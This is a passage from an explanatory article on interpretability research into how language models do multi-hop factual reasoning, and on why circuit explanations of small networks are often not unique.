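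The timing evidence is less consistent across the other models. The first hop came later in failures for four of the six, but slightly earlier for the other two. The correct final answer was readable in 33% to 65% of failures, depending on the model, so the second hop may sometimes have succeeded without determining the output. *Opening the Black Box* describes another possible cause, in which strong activations for the intermediate answer outweigh those for the final one.

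Biran and colleagues tested their explanation by back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and ran the model from there, so that early layers could process the later activation. In 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

These figures are upper limits on what back-patching could repair in practice, because the researchers chose the best pair of layers after seeing the results. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs, so some repairs could be due to chance. Still, the method adds no weights or facts, so its successes suggest that many failures come from how the model uses its knowledge.

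Other evidence also suggested that the second hop was the limiting step. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence overall that models perform the first hop internally, but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models did better at the first hop but showed no clear improvement at the second. The results varied widely by type of question, and for some types the evidence suggested that models used both hops in more than 80% of prompts.

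### Answers that appear before the intermediate

It is now less certain that models resolve the first hop before the second. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and LLaMA 3 8B, on questions that each model had answered correctly.

On four-hop questions, LLaMA's final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions, the intermediate answer was readable first on average, as expected, but many individual questions did not follow this order. The table includes only questions for which both answers were readable in LLaMA.

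| Hops | Questions | Final answer readable before the first intermediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once, partly from the wording of the question, and that attention in later layers selects among them. For example, a question that ends by asking for a capital might lead the model to recall some likely cities before it has identified the country. *Opening the Black Box* also describes models that answer some questions by associating the subject directly with the answer, without representing the intermediate.

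The early readings could also be partly noise. Patchscopes can produce random text from early layers, which may happen to include a common country or city. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least related to the questions, the order in LLaMA's four-hop average stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. A similar filter applied separately to each question left a gap of 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, even on four-hop questions, the first intermediate answer came at layer 5.4, well before the final one at layer 9.5.

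A readable answer may play no part in producing the output, as with the numbers at filler dots. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. To test for this, Liu and colleagues corrupted activations at different positions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer activations near the end of the question mattered more than those at its subject, and their influence grew with the number of hops. In LLaMA, the stronger model, early-layer activations near the end mattered much less than those at the subject.

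Both accounts can explain why back-patching works. If hops happen in sequence, the late activation gets another pass through the layers that store the second fact. If recall is more diffuse, the same activation makes the right answer easier to recall in early layers. Back-patching is therefore useful evidence that the original run is missing something, but it doesn't identify what.

### Repairing the second hop

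In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further by training small transformers from scratch, so that they knew exactly what the networks had learned. Their eight-layer network learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. Its training also included two-hop questions, but these used only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

The ordinary network eventually answered all new two-hop questions correctly when its training had included combining both facts. The table compares it with a modified network described below.

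| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-hop questions | Practised in two-hop questions | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Practised in two-hop questions | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised in two-hop questions | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

The pattern suggests that the second hop was the obstacle, and patching supported this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 activation for an intermediate answer with the activation for the same entity from a different fact. After enough training, the network could still complete the second hop for questions of the kind it had practised. The first hop was therefore producing an activation that later layers could use, at least if they had learned to do the second hop.

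The failures probably occur because the upper layers don't learn to look up facts when the network is trained on single facts. When the network answers a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output token. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must use an internal result to look up the next fact, which they may never have done with that fact. A linear formula could predict the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly for one-hop questions, but much less well for two-hop questions.

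Zhang and colleagues then improved the suspected step in two ways. In one experiment, they gave the upper layers extra training on the neglected facts, presented as activations instead of tokens. The training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on the ones the model had been getting wrong. Of these experiments, this is the most like adding more of one enzyme in a metabolic pathway, because the researchers targeted one step and measured the effect on the whole process.

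In the other, they trained a looped network that used the same four layers twice, for a total depth of still eight layers. Its accuracy rose sharply. The shared layers forced internal results into a format similar to the network's original inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured this by the cosine similarity between an entity's activations at layers 1 and 5. Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It rose from about 0 in the ordinary network to 0.81 in the looped one. On questions built from real facts in ordinary language, looped networks scored 74% to 79% when only the second fact was unpractised, and 62% to 66% when both were.

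These results give good support to one guess based on behaviour, that a network may complete a lookup but leave the result in a form the next lookup can't use. That guess might explain why Opus 4.5 could add two numerical facts but rarely name the element whose atomic number was the sum. The results also count against treating hops as independent, because the second hop depends on where the first stores its result and in what form.

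The idea that models simply run out of layers has more mixed support. Biran and colleagues' findings fit it, but the looped network improved without extra depth. Performance seems to depend on what the upper layers can do as well as how many there are. This could explain why Balesni and colleagues' model failed even after they placed the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones.

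Subramani's suggestion that looping helps GPT-6 Astra is now more plausible, although reports of Astra's design are uncertain. None of the experiments that looked inside networks included Astra, Gemini 3 Pro or the Opus models. Outside researchers can't examine those models' activations, so the link between their accuracy curves and the mechanisms in small open models remains an inference.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

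Even complete access to a network may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A researcher might hope to learn which one the network uses by locating a circuit and working out what each unit does.

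Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted each unit as a logic gate, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

For example, suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If we count everything above 0.25 as "on", the unit computes OR. If we count only values above 0.75 as "on", it computes AND. Both readings match the activations perfectly, and the choice between them affects how we interpret later units.

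Searching the network for a given formula didn't solve the problem, because formulas for two incompatible algorithms both passed a demanding causal test. Méloux and colleagues changed an intermediate value in each formula, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each formula.

The median network had 38 circuit interpretations when each hidden layer had two units, and about 910,000 when each had five. No network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

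Some of these circuits may differ very little, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But the logic-gate interpretations can't be dismissed this way, because they describe different computations.

### How much does this matter?

One reply is that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, and it works fairly well for finding what limits a model. Researchers can weaken or improve a component in the whole network and measure the change in accuracy without choosing among the 85 circuits. The ambiguity matters again when they want to describe the component as "the second hop" or predict what would happen with untested inputs. Two explanations that agree on every tested change may still disagree on a new one.

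Training on several tasks can also reduce the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, and then showed no clear change. Preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out. Language models learn many tasks, which might leave fewer possible explanations for each, but they are also much larger, which might leave more. We can't tell from the small networks which effect would be stronger.

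Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They studied five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights on a copying task, in which the model should follow a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the models' training text. They obtained 75 circuits with an automated method that repeatedly removes the connections with the least effect.

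The models seem to have used largely the same mechanisms for rare and common tokens, although the circuits found for them had different connections and those for rare tokens were larger. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models could also use activations from one group in place of those from another. Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also found different circuits, so many of the differences came from the search.

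This result would mean little if the tests could never detect separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer after another. In the six networks where direct tests had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the same procedure found differences in both the circuits and what they did.

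The way researchers evaluate a circuit can also hide its faults. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, even those the search removed. In the copying experiment, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The copying experiment answers only part of Méloux and colleagues' objection. It shows that different sets of connections can carry out what seems to be the same computation, but not which algorithm that computation follows. It could also miss advantages of less than about one to three percentage points for a particular group of tokens, and it did not test for specialisation at individual token positions or inside components. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. When looking for a limiting step, it is better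 to start patching with those connections than with any single circuit.
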